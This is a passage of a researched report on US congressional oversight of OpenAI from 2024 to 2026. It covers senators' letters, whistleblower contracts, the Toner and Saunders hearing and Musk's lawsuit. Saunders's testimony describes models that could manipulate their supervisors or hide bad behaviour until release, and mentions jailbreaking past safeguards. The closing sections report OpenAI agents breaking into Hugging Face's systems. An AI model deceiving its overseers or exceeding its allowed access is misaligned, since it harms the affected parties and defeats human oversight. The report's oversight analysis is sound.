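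OpenAI's original announcement partly supports Kwon's version of the pledge. It called the superalignment team the company's "chief basic research bet" and said OpenAI expected many other teams to contribute, so The Verge oversimplified a little when it described the pledge as a promise to that team. But the announcement was specific about the problem OpenAI wanted to solve, which was the safety of AI systems smarter than people. Safety work across a whole company can include teaching a chatbot to refuse abusive requests, which OpenAI would need to do anyway to sell its products. If such work counts, OpenAI could fulfill Kwon's version of the pledge without doing anything more about AI systems smarter than people.

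The size of the pledge was also easy to misread. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. The senators asked about 20 percent of "its computing resources", which sounds like a fifth of whatever the company has at any given time. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, a fifth of the original amount would be only 2% of the new total. Kwon's phrase "we had secured" was accurate but did little to correct the misunderstanding, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reported a promise of 20% of the company's computing resources. Kwon's answer on the pledge also gave no figure for what OpenAI had spent so far. Since the original four years run until July 2027, an outsider could hardly show that the company had broken its word.

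Kwon promised that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement clauses against current or former employees unless the agreement was mutual, meaning the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI had announced the same exception on 23 May, when Kwon apologised for the distress the contracts had caused, Bloomberg (2024) reported. The exception is defensible because a person who bargained for the company's silence may want to keep the bargain. But senior staff and those who left after a dispute are the most likely to have negotiated such terms, and they may know the most about what went wrong.

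OpenAI almost immediately stopped mentioning the exception in its public statements. On 1 August its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company had voided the provisions "for all current and former employees", and Altman's post that day didn't mention an exception either. Anyone with a mutual agreement who relied on those statements could have wrongly believed they were free to speak.

OpenAI's reply was weakest on tender offers. The senators had also asked the company to remove any contract terms that it could use to punish critics, and they gave exclusion from tender offers as their example. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees who want to sell them generally have to wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges. A former employee left out of one would keep her shares but might have no practical way to sell them.

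Kwon answered that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whatever agreements people had signed. Within days, an online critic pointed out that this repeated the company's existing assurance and did not answer the question about sales. The critic did not think OpenAI had much to gain by excluding people from sales, and noted that it had told staff something about including former employees. That makes the omission harder to understand, since Kwon could have removed the worry in one sentence. Until he did, a former employee considering speaking out still had a financial reason to keep quiet.

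Kwon pointed to the Integrity Line, an anonymous hotline where staff could report concerns about AI safety or breaches of law and policy. He added that the employee handbook prohibited retaliation and made clear that staff could report to any national, federal, state or local agency. On paper, this gave OpenAI's own employees the protection it demanded from its suppliers. Kwon did not tell the senators whether employees trusted the hotline enough to use it. The senators had also asked, based on a New York Times report about a hack at OpenAI, whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity. The same critic counted this among the important questions Kwon had ignored.

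The senators wanted OpenAI to commit to letting government agencies test its next foundation model before release. Kwon did not commit to this, but his most substantial news was that the company was "moving towards an agreement" to give early access to the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body that the Biden administration had created to evaluate advanced AI. Altman said the purpose was to advance "the science of AI evaluations". Neither man described the institute as having any power over a model that did badly in its tests, and a week later Warren and Trahan asked whether it would be able to delay or halt a release.

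They also followed up on OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, which Kwon had said would approve the release of models above a certain capability threshold. They asked what the threshold was and how the board reached its decisions.

### Two letters without a public reply

OpenAI answered Grassley through the press. Bourgeois told the Washington Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' right to go to government agencies, and Altman wrote that he wanted staff to "feel comfortable" raising concerns. But Grassley's spokesperson, Clare Slattery, said OpenAI had not yet provided the employment agreements his staff had requested in July.

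There is no public record that it did so later. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a later press release from Senator Chuck Grassley's office about his bill, still referred to AI companies' "alleged use" of restrictive agreements. This is weak evidence, because lawyers often use the word "alleged", but a senator who had obtained the contracts might have quoted from them.

Warren and Trahan seem to have done no better. In a May 2026 letter to Altman, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee complained that OpenAI had not disclosed details of the audit committee, and he asked for much the same information that Warren and Trahan had wanted 21 months earlier. OpenAI may have answered Warren and Trahan privately, but if so, the answer did not reach the Oversight Committee.

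Only the Schatz group got a formal reply that became public, perhaps because the lawmakers requested different things. Kwon could answer most of that group's questions with a description or an assurance. Grassley, Warren and Trahan wanted contracts, old handbooks, internal notices and counts of complaints. Whistleblowers had just asked the SEC to take action against OpenAI, so its lawyers would have had good reason to be careful with such records.

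### What changed after the letters

OpenAI made its main concessions to employees before any of the eight lawmakers wrote. It introduced the hotline in March 2024. By 23 May it had released former employees from non-disparagement clauses, except mutual ones, and promised to remove them from its exit paperwork. It also created the safety and security committee that month. Departing staff and the journalists who published the contracts deserve most of the credit for the exit agreement changes.

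OpenAI took some smaller steps in July, sending staff a second notice about the clauses and updating its documents. The Schatz letter, the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC or the first call from Grassley's staff may have encouraged this. The Decoder's *U.S. senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* noted that OpenAI also published several statements on X, "possibly in response to the letter". They covered the safety committee, the company's framework for assessing dangerous capabilities and its revision of the contracts, all of which were already under way.

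On 29 August the AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic giving it access to major new models before and after their public release. The agreements also covered joint research and advice to the companies on improving safety. They gave the institute no authority to block a release, which settled the point that Warren and Trahan had raised. The senators' questions may have sped up OpenAI's agreement, but they probably did not start the negotiations. The talks were already well advanced nine days after the Schatz group wrote, and Anthropic signed at the same time although none of the three letters was addressed to it.

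The other important change came on 16 September, when OpenAI reorganised the safety and security committee. Altman left it, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board in August, became chair. OpenAI said the committee would receive briefings on the safety evaluations of major models and could, with the full board, delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. Members of Congress later treated Kolter as someone to hold responsible. A June 2026 letter from the Office of Representative Foushee (2026), about reports linking chatbots to shootings and suicides, lists him first among its recipients.

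This arrangement was the closest OpenAI came to what the lawmakers had wanted. The Schatz group had asked about independent experts on the committee, and Warren and Trahan had asked who could veto a release. It also partly addressed the problem behind the 2023 crisis by giving directors a defined role in checking what management told them about safety. Adam D'Angelo, the only director who voted to dismiss Altman and kept his seat, was on the committee. But the committee's members were still OpenAI directors, and the arrangement concerned product launches, so it did not settle what the board could do about a chief executive it distrusted.

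The letters also probably did not cause the change. OpenAI set up the committee in May and gave it 90 days to review the company's safety processes, so recommendations were due by the end of the summer in any case. Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the OpenAI whistleblowers, told the Washington Post in July that the Schatz group's requests were "not sufficient" and that Congress must hold hearings. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing the day after OpenAI announced the new committee.

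## What did former insiders tell the Senate in September 2024?

On 17 September 2024, Helen Toner and William Saunders testified under oath about OpenAI to a Senate subcommittee. Toner was one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, and Saunders was a researcher who had resigned that February. They said that OpenAI tested its models but let commercial pressure limit the testing, and that employees who objected had little legal protection. They said almost nothing new about the dismissal. Toner owed OpenAI confidentiality, and most of the senators wanted to talk about other things.

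The former insiders testified before the same subcommittee that had warmly welcomed Altman in May 2023. Richard Blumenthal still chaired it, and Josh Hawley was still the ranking member. Blumenthal's office had announced the session in *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* as the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress, with a focus on experts' "firsthand experience in the industry".

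The Senate Judiciary Committee's official hearing page, *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists two more witnesses. Margaret Mitchell had started Google's "Ethical AI" team and now worked at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for download. David Evan Harris had worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023. He now taught at the University of California, Berkeley, and was helping to draft state bills on deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video of real people.

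Nobody spoke for OpenAI or any other developer, and Mitchell appeared in a personal capacity. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had all testified at earlier hearings in the series. Hawley welcomed the change, saying that the executives "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying". But it also meant that no one in the room could dispute the witnesses' facts or give OpenAI's side.

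### What the board taught Toner

Toner (2024) wrote in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* that people in policy circles treated talk of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning AI roughly as smart as a human, as science fiction or marketing, while people inside the companies trying to build it took it seriously. She wrote that many of them expected to succeed within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. Many also believed AGI could be extremely dangerous.

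Toner based her case for regulation on how little anyone knew about AI models. She said scientists had no agreed way to measure a model's capabilities or risks, and current safety methods were "bandaids" that would probably fail as the systems improved. Meanwhile, companies were under pressure to raise billions of dollars, beat rivals and recruit scarce researchers. Since they knew when they wanted to launch but not how much testing was enough, Toner thought it unsurprising that in some companies the launch date determined how much safety work staff could do beforehand.

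She then wrote that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line", and that policymakers therefore had to step in. Blumenthal later read the sentence back to her.

When Blumenthal asked Toner what she meant by this, acknowledging that there were limits on what she could discuss, she cited two product launches that the press had already reported. She may also have meant November 2023, when directors with no financial stake lost to a workforce whose shares were worth a great deal, but her written testimony mentions the crisis only as "the well-documented events of last November".

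The first was the test of GPT-4 in India. OpenAI had set up a deployment safety board to coordinate with Microsoft on the safety of products that used OpenAI's models. Early in that arrangement, Microsoft was planning a very large launch. Toner said that Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval, according to the transcript published by Hendrix.

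The episode shows that the guardrail was weak, since Microsoft could bypass it. It is weaker evidence that money overrode safety inside OpenAI because, as Toner said, Microsoft broke the rule. She did not explain whether anyone at OpenAI had agreed to the test, how the directors learned of it or what they did next, and Blumenthal did not ask. Those answers would have shown whether OpenAI's leaders had ignored their own safety board or a much larger partner had ignored them. The question still mattered in 2024 because, seven weeks before the hearing, Jason Kwon had described the same board to a group of senators as a check on OpenAI's most capable models.

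Toner's second example was GPT-4o. She said OpenAI launched the model the day before a Google event that the company knew might upstage it, and that people inside OpenAI had raised concerns that the company could not fully carry out its safety commitments in time. Toner had left the board about six months before the launch, and she acknowledged that this information had come out after she left.

Newspapers had already reported both incidents. Toner added her judgement, as a former director, that they were typical. Her testimony has some value because she had seen how OpenAI worked from the inside, and she would have been reckless to repeat the India story under oath if she knew it was wrong. But the senators could not check her judgement against the internal events that had presumably shaped it.

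### Did Altman mislead the Senate?

Hawley went next and began with an accusation Toner had made publicly earlier in 2024, that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about "the small number of formal safety processes" that OpenAI had. He asked her to elaborate, partly because of what Altman had told the same subcommittee.

Toner answered as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. She said one process she had in mind was the deployment safety board. This added to the record by connecting her complaint about Altman's candour to a particular safety procedure, but she did not say what Altman had told the directors about it, or why it was wrong. She liked the idea of OpenAI's newer preparedness framework, its procedure for assessing dangerous capabilities, but worried that the company had reassigned the respected expert who ran the team behind it.

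Hawley did not return to what Altman had told the directors. When he introduced the subject, he said, slightly inaccurately, that Toner had left the board partly because she felt unable to oversee Altman. She had left as part of the deal that brought Altman back, but she did not correct him.

Hawley read out two of Altman's assurances from 2023. Altman had said that OpenAI made "significant efforts to ensure that safety is built into our systems at all levels", and that before every release it carried out extensive testing, got outside review and put in place "robust safety and monitoring systems". Hawley asked Toner whether, in her experience, that was accurate.

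"I believe it is possible to characterize the company's activities accurately that way," she replied. "Yes." She added, "The question is how much is enough?" She also wanted to know who made those decisions and what incentives drove them.

Toner's testimony makes it hard to claim that Altman lied to the Senate. Few people had more reason than she did to call his statement false, or were better placed to know. She had helped to remove him for a lack of candour and had since publicly accused him of deceiving the board. Yet when Hawley gave her an obvious chance to call the statement false, she declined. Her testimony therefore does not establish the false statement that perjury requires.

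But her answer doesn't clear Altman of leaving a misleading impression. His assurances mostly describe kinds of activity, in words such as "extensive" and "robust" that have no fixed meaning. With GPT-4o, OpenAI could say that it had consulted outside experts and done what Altman described, even though it had squeezed the final tests into a week. Toner drew a similar contrast when she told the senators that a company might involve its safety team from the start of a product, or might hand the team something a couple of weeks before the deadline and ask it to do its best. She added that she was not referring to any specific incident at OpenAI.

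The India test is the strongest example of something Altman arguably should have told the senators but didn't. It took place in 2022, the year before he testified, and showed that a model could reach the public before the safety board had approved it. But his assurance was about systems that OpenAI released, and Microsoft had released this one. No one at the hearing established what Altman knew about the test when he testified. It seems fair to conclude that he gave the subcommittee a favourable general description and that the senators had not asked for the details that would have complicated it.

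Toner accused Altman of misinforming the directors and also accepted that his words to the Senate could be accurate. These claims are compatible because they concern different levels of detail. Directors need to know whether a particular procedure worked on a particular occasion, and she said he had given them wrong information at that level. The senators had received, and accepted, much more general statements. We can therefore learn very little from her answer to Hawley about whether Altman was honest with his board, which was the complaint behind the 2023 crisis.

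Hawley tried once more, asking whether OpenAI was doing enough to vet its products and protect the public. Toner said it depended on how fast the company's research progressed. She had serious concerns if OpenAI's most aggressive predictions were right, and was somewhat less worried if they were wrong.

### Six proposals, none about boards

Most of the six measures Toner proposed were meant to make more of a company's safety work visible and let someone else check it. That is the obvious remedy if the problem is that nobody outside the company can judge whether the work is enough.

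1. Require developers of high-stakes AI to disclose their training data, capability and safety tests, risk management, internal use of models and real-world incidents. Toner suggested starting with the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rules for advanced AI, which Congress could write into statute.
2. Pay for research into how to measure AI and make it safe, through agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.
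3. Build up independent auditing, for example by requiring audits of some systems and creating a federal authority to license the auditors. Companies could show confidential material to a vetted auditor without publishing it.
4. Strengthen whistleblower protection so that employees have a clear legal channel for safety concerns that existing law doesn't cover.
5. Bring more technical expertise into government, above all by simplifying hiring.
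6. Clarify who is liable when AI causes harm.

Toner defended the last proposal when John Kennedy asked why existing contract and injury law wasn't adequate. She replied that the law did not make clear which of the companies involved in a product should be responsible for an unintended result. She said that the usual comparison was faulty software, and that many experts thought liability had worked poorly there.

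None of the six measures concerns a company's board. They would not require a chief executive to give directors accurate information, nor would they help directors who had lost confidence in him to remove him permanently. Toner knew more about that problem than almost anyone, and the simplest explanation for the omission is that she had stopped expecting internal governance to work. Saunders had signed the employees' open letter of June 2024 and attached it to his testimony. The letter made the point more directly, stating that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and that "we do not believe bespoke structures of corporate governance are sufficient to change this".

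Outside rules would apply whoever controlled the board, which is a good argument for that view. But the board would still matter, because an auditor can report that a safety test was poor, and someone inside the company still has to decide whether to delay the product.

Toner also answered the common objection that regulation slows innovation. She said that some kinds do and some don't. Her example was credit cards, where rules that made banks pay for fraud gave them a reason to invent better security. Saunders thought that a large AI disaster would damage the industry more than regulation would, much as the Chernobyl accident had set back nuclear power. He favoured publishing strict requirements in advance and applying them only when tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability.

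The other objection is that regulation would let China win. Toner called this "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate". She said China was already regulating its AI sector heavily, and had economic troubles and limited access to advanced chips. She still thought competition with China mattered, and it remained a large part of her work. In April 2026 she addressed the full committee at a hearing on Chinese theft of American innovation (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

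### What Saunders saw

Saunders had worked at OpenAI for three years, on the team that became the superalignment team. His strongest evidence was about security. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that for long periods there were vulnerabilities that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. The trade news outlet Broadband Breakfast quoted him on this the same day in *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024).

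He was describing conditions he had worked under, and OpenAI's records could have confirmed or refuted his account. He said OpenAI was reluctant to adopt security measures that slowed researchers down or made extra work for them, because it had a goal called "maintaining research velocity". Senators had asked OpenAI in July whether employees had raised concerns about cybersecurity, and Kwon had not answered. This former employee could have told them, but nobody asked him when the vulnerabilities existed, whether he or others had reported them, or whether OpenAI had fixed them before he left.

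Saunders accepted that OpenAI had pioneered some tests for dangerous capabilities, but said that it had "repeatedly prioritized" deployment over rigour. Later in the hearing, he said that OpenAI would tell customers a product would ship by a certain date. The amount of safety work, he said, was then "determined after picking how quickly you want to ship", and subject to office politics.

Saunders left OpenAI in February 2024, before the testing of GPT-4o in May, so his account suggests that the rush reported in the press was not limited to a single week. But he did not name a rushed release or a test that staff had shortened, and a senator would have needed both to prove that OpenAI had broken a particular promise.

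He was more pessimistic about the work of his old team. Developers train AI systems by having people reward them when they appear to do the right thing. He said this becomes unreliable if a system learns to manipulate its supervisors or hide bad behaviour until after release. The superalignment team was supposed to find better methods, and its members "had to figure it out as we went along". The team no longer existed, and its leaders and many of its main researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

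On this last point, Saunders was partly reporting the experience of others, since the leaders resigned three months after he did. But one of them, Jan Leike, had been his manager and had published a similar complaint, part of which Blumenthal read aloud. Saunders said OpenAI wasn't ready for models that could help novices make biological weapons or carry out new kinds of cyberattacks. He said it would have to secure such models against theft and solve "jailbreaking", the tricks people use to get past a model's safeguards.

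At the end of the hearing, Blumenthal asked for predictions of when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders put the odds that "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" would exist in roughly three years at 10% or more, and said that many of his former colleagues at OpenAI talked in similar terms.

Saunders's 10% was his estimate of the chance that someone would build a system capable of causing a catastrophe within three years, not the chance of a catastrophe itself. He thought that building such a system would probably take longer, and he did not explain how he had arrived at the number. He used it to explain why he resigned. He did not feel comfortable working for an organisation that would not take the possibility seriously and prepare for it as fully as it could.

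Saunders told the senators that "OpenAI will say that they are improving," but that he and other former employees doubted it would be ready in time. OpenAI had been saying all summer that it was improving. It had denied cutting corners on GPT-4o and said it had released staff from the contracts that stopped them criticising it. These statements do not answer his account of the security failures. No company witness was present, so the senators heard only one side, although it came from someone who had worked at the company.

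### Dangerous but legal

Blumenthal asked the witnesses to say more about whistleblowers, and Saunders described the exit agreement that tied departing employees' equity to their silence. The press had reported its terms in May, but Saunders was testifying under oath as a former employee to whom it applied.

He said it had made him aware of the legal position of staff who want to talk about problems at a company. They don't know which part of the government would understand a given concern or could act on it, so he wanted an official point of contact. He also asked for protection that would apply when an employee suspected a harm or risk to society, even if the company had broken no law.

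Toner said the second request was necessary because Congress had regulated technology so little that many of the practices that worried insiders were legal, and it was very unclear whether existing whistleblower protections covered people who reported them.

An engineer might believe that her company has rushed its test of whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. In September 2024 Congress had set no standard for such tests, so she could not report the company for violating one. If the company had told investors that its testing was thorough, she might have a complaint for the Securities and Exchange Commission. But she would have to guess whether her concern was, in Toner's words, "enough of a financial issue". If she guessed wrong and the company fired her, she might have no legal protection.

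The whistleblowers who wrote to the SEC in July avoided this problem because they complained about contracts that allegedly broke one of the agency's own rules. An employee whose only complaint is that a product is dangerous has no such rule to cite.

Mitchell said she had tried to work out when she could speak up and when doing so would break a non-disclosure agreement, but no one at work could tell her. "It's you and you alone," she said, against a rich company whose lawyers are ready for the smallest mistake. She suggested an agency that employees could call with hypothetical questions, and training on whistleblowing for new staff.

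Blumenthal said that a company's failure to develop safety features might not be illegal, even if it was unethical and harmful, so a strict reading of whistleblower law might not cover an employee who reported it. Luskin (2024) centred her account of the hearing, *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry*, on this exchange. She worked for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so she had a professional interest in the subject, but her account agrees with the full transcript.

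Congress could close the gap in two ways. It could make more of the dangerous conduct illegal, for example by requiring independent tests, so that an employee who reported a skipped test would be reporting a violation. Or it could protect people who report serious danger, whether or not the conduct is legal. Toner thought the need for protection went "hand in hand with the lack of other rules", which suggests that the need would shrink as Congress wrote more rules. It would probably never disappear, because a new technology can create dangers that no legislator has thought of. *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, a post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy by someone who attended the hearing, recommended protection specific to the AI industry until regulation catches up.

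The second approach has a difficulty that nobody at the hearing discussed. A violation of law is fairly definite, but an employee could describe almost any disagreement about a launch as a risk to society. Companies also have legitimate secrets, including some that would be dangerous to publish. The open letter that Saunders attached partly addresses these problems. Its signatories accepted that companies could protect trade secrets and that, once an adequate process existed, employees should first raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. Until then, they wanted employees to be free to go public. Anyone drafting a bill would still have to decide how serious a risk must be to qualify.

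### The same incentives at Google and Meta

Mitchell and Harris, who had never worked at OpenAI, helped show that its problems were common in the industry. Mitchell (2024) wrote in *Oversight of AI* that promotions and raises at Google also pushed staff to release as much as possible, and that they got little credit for foresight because "you're not promoted for the bad headlines that never exist". She told the senators that people who worked on safety were therefore promoted more slowly and were less likely to reach positions from which they could change the company.

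At Google, she addressed this by introducing "model cards" with colleagues. These short documents describe what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. An employee can launch a model card as a product, so this kind of cautious work counts towards a promotion.

Harris had heard much the same at Facebook. An acquaintance told him they would never join a team like his, because its members had nothing to put in their performance reviews except that something bad hadn't happened. The two safety teams he had worked on no longer existed. He also told the senators an industry joke in which the senators are a bear chasing the technology companies. In the joke, a company doesn't need to outrun the bear as long as it can point to another company that is doing worse.

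Harris used Facebook's history to argue that voluntary restraint fails. In 2018 the company decided to show its users fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. TikTok drew away users who wanted viral videos, and Facebook and Instagram were now trying to win them back with the same sort of video. Harris also said he had watched lobbyists in California persuade legislators to change "shall" to "may" at the last moment, which made a legal duty optional.

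If Mitchell and Harris were right, a different chief executive or a stronger board at OpenAI would not have solved much, because less cautious rivals would have put pressure on a more cautious OpenAI. Saunders agreed that the incentives applied to the whole industry, and Blumenthal said he was not singling out OpenAI. Seeing the problem as industry-wide strengthens the argument for a law that binds every company, but it also gave senators less reason to investigate what had happened at OpenAI.

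Toner and Saunders based much of their case on the possibility that human-level AI would arrive soon, but Mitchell said she did not know what it would mean for a system to have human-level intelligence. She thought the pursuit of AGI might be "inherently problematic" and preferred models built for specific tasks, which developers can test more thoroughly.

Leach (2026) raises a related objection to all six hearings in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*. She argues that senators adopted the industry's assumptions, including that AI's advance is inevitable, and that this distracted them from harms already taking place. Her claim that the witnesses came overwhelmingly from the industry is too strong, since her list of 21 also includes academics, news executives and a state official. The examples she quotes also come from the earlier hearings. Still, a critic could fairly say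 that Toner and Saunders shared the industry's belief in AGI even as they attacked its conduct.

Harris thought lawmakers didn't need to settle this argument. He had met with many computer scientists who were trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity, and they wanted almost the same policies as he did: licensing, registration, liability and a way to identify AI-generated content. Blumenthal liked this answer, which fit the framework he and Hawley had been promoting for a year.

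### Where the senators' questions went

Seven senators asked questions, most in five-minute rounds while a vote took place elsewhere. Only Blumenthal and Hawley asked about OpenAI's conduct.

| Senator | Main subjects | Asked how OpenAI had behaved? |
|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal (Democrat) | Safety teams, Toner's time on the board, Leike's resignation, whistleblowers, staff incentives, elections, images of child abuse, open models | Yes |
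| Hawley (Republican) | Altman's assurances, OpenAI's safety procedures, China | Yes |
| Durbin (Democrat) | Whether the government has enough expertise to regulate AI | No |
| Kennedy (Republican) | Telling people when they are dealing with AI, licensing, liability | No |
| Klobuchar (Democrat) | Payment for journalism, deepfakes in elections | No |
| Padilla (Democrat) | The AI Safety Institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, training data | No |
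| Blackburn (Republican) | Meta's use of people's posts, privacy, AI agents, imitation of performers | No |

The senators often raised subjects on which they already had bills. Amy Klobuchar had two on election deepfakes, one with Hawley. Both had cleared the Rules Committee, and she complained that Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, was holding them up. Marsha Blackburn wanted a federal privacy law before Congress did anything else on AI, and asked about Meta's plan to train its models on British users' public posts. Toner pointed out that Meta was already doing this with the posts of Americans, who had no comparable privacy law to stop it.

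Among the other five, Alex Padilla asked the questions most closely related to OpenAI. He asked about the August 2024 agreements that gave the AI Safety Institute access to new models. Toner welcomed the agreements but had not seen the details, and said a lot would depend on when the institute got access and how much. She expected much of the testing to happen in private, so she advised Congress to ask the institute directly whether it had the contracts, money and staff it needed.

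Blumenthal spent much of his later questioning on elections and children. He cited a Stanford Internet Observatory report that found thousands of known images of child sexual abuse in data used to train AI. He also cited a survey in which one in ten preteens and teenagers said friends or classmates had used AI to make sexual images of other children.

This led to the only moment when a witness heard her own employer criticized. Harris said that Mitchell's employer, Hugging Face, still hosted versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on such material, after the company he held responsible for the original had taken it down. Mitchell said that she had not known this and would follow it up. She explained that searching for the images can itself break the law, and asked for the government's help. The exchange was brief and polite, but the senators got an admission and an explanation,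 which they could not get from OpenAI that afternoon.

The day before the hearing, OpenAI had announced that its reorganised safety committee could, with the full board, delay a release. No senator asked Toner whether directors would really be able to use that power, although she was the first of the directors who had dismissed Altman to testify before this subcommittee. It was reasonable for senators to ask about harms that were already happening, and Harris had been invited largely because he knew about them, but those questions took up some of the limited time.

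## Has Congress examined the board crisis itself under oath?

Congress has hardly examined the board crisis under oath. Josh Hawley's brief questioning of Helen Toner in September 2024 is the only sworn exchange found in Congress about Altman's dismissal. No committee seems to have questioned Altman about it under oath, or to have called the other directors who removed him or the people who replaced them. The fullest sworn account came in the spring of 2026, in a federal courtroom in Oakland, California, during a lawsuit over a different matter.

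### Altman before the Commerce Committee

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 to testify to the Commerce Committee about competition with China. Chairman Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, opened by praising the light rules of the early internet and attacking President Biden's executive order on AI. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, talked about chips, electricity and export controls. Neither mentioned OpenAI's board in an opening statement. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*, described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential.

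No exchange about the dismissal has turned up from that hearing. One may still exist, since the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), lists statements by 22 senators and written questions to Altman from nine. Several of them had reason to ask. Brian Schatz and Ben Ray Luján had signed the July 2024 letter about OpenAI's safety work, and Amy Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn had both questioned the panel that included Toner. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, which had offered Altman a job during the crisis, testified alongside him. Altman also gave the senators an opening to ask about it when he wrote in his prepared statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), that OpenAI "is not a normal company and never will be".

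An answer might not have been sworn testimony anyway, because the official record shows no oath between Cruz's introductions and Altman's opening statement. Altman had testified under oath in May 2023.

| Date | Who testified, and where | Subject | Did the dismissal come up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September 2024 | Toner and William Saunders, Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Rules for AI | Yes. Hawley asked, and Toner tied her complaint to one safety procedure |
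| 8 May 2025 | Altman, Senate Commerce Committee | Competition with China | No exchange has turned up |
| April 2026 | Toner, Senate Judiciary Committee | Chinese theft of American innovation | No exchange has turned up |
| April and May 2026 | Altman, Toner, Tasha McCauley, Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and others, federal court | Musk's lawsuit | Yes, from several witnesses |

Altman also stayed in private contact with Congress. On 29 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, he met lawmakers in Washington and then told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026). Such meetings leave no transcript, so outsiders cannot tell whether a lawmaker asked about the 2023 board crisis.

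### What came out in Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk's lawyers had a much better reason than most senators to dwell on Altman's dismissal. According to Fortune (2026), the main questions in the case were whether Altman and Greg Brockman had made promises to Musk that created a charitable trust, whether they had then broken it, and whether they had unjustly enriched themselves. The answers depended largely on whom the jury believed. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* describes how Musk's lawyers used the dismissal to argue that even OpenAI's board had not trusted its chief executive.

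OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Toner and McCauley spoke about the decision to fire Altman. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) named them among several witnesses who described concerns about his truthfulness. Sutskever testified that he had spent more than a year collecting examples of Altman's failings as a leader.

Jurors also watched a video deposition that Murati, who had briefly replaced Altman, gave under oath outside the courtroom. Asked whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023, she paused for a long time and said "Not always", according to The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. She said he had undermined her work and set executives against one another. In a 2022 memo to him, she had complained that constant panic about projects, people and goals was causing chaos.

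This testimony makes the dismissal look less like a sudden reaction to a product or a research breakthrough, because senior people had long been unhappy with how Altman ran the company. Some of their complaints were about ordinary management, which fits WilmerHale's reference to "internal management challenges". The testimony is also consistent with the firm's view that the directors acted hastily, since a board can act hastily on an old grievance.

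But Musk's lawyers wanted to discredit Altman, and Murati and Sutskever had both clashed with him and left OpenAI. Altman maintained under cross-examination that he was honest, according to Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026).

The court did not have to decide between these accounts, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI CEO* reported that the nine jurors agreed on this in less than two hours after a three-week trial. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* noted that the allegations of manipulation against Altman remained largely unresolved. Musk said he would appeal, according to UNB, but an appeal would first have to overcome the time limit.

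Members of Congress seem to have made little or no use of this evidence. No letter or hearing has turned up in which a member cites the trial testimony about the dismissal. James Comer wrote his May 2026 letter to Altman during the trial, but he relied on a newspaper article for the former directors' complaint about Altman's investments. The trial brought out documents about Altman's stakes in companies that worked with OpenAI. A committee could read that record without summoning anyone and compare it with what Altman had told the Senate.

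### Hawley's investigation

On 9 September 2026, Hawley opened the most formal Senate inquiry into OpenAI to date, as chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee's subcommittee on disaster management. The inquiry concerns the Hugging Face break-in. In a six-page letter, he gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions and hand over documents about the incident and OpenAI's internal policies more broadly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) and MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. CyberScoop quotes Hawley saying he would also look into "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products".

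Hawley called OpenAI "reckless". He alleged that the company knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue, and he complained that it had redacted important details from its report. He drew on an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, whose team had spent six days at OpenAI. MeriTalk pointed out that the assessment did not determine when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing. Hawley acknowledged the assessment's limited scope and argued that this was why he needed more information.

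In a brief public response, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026).

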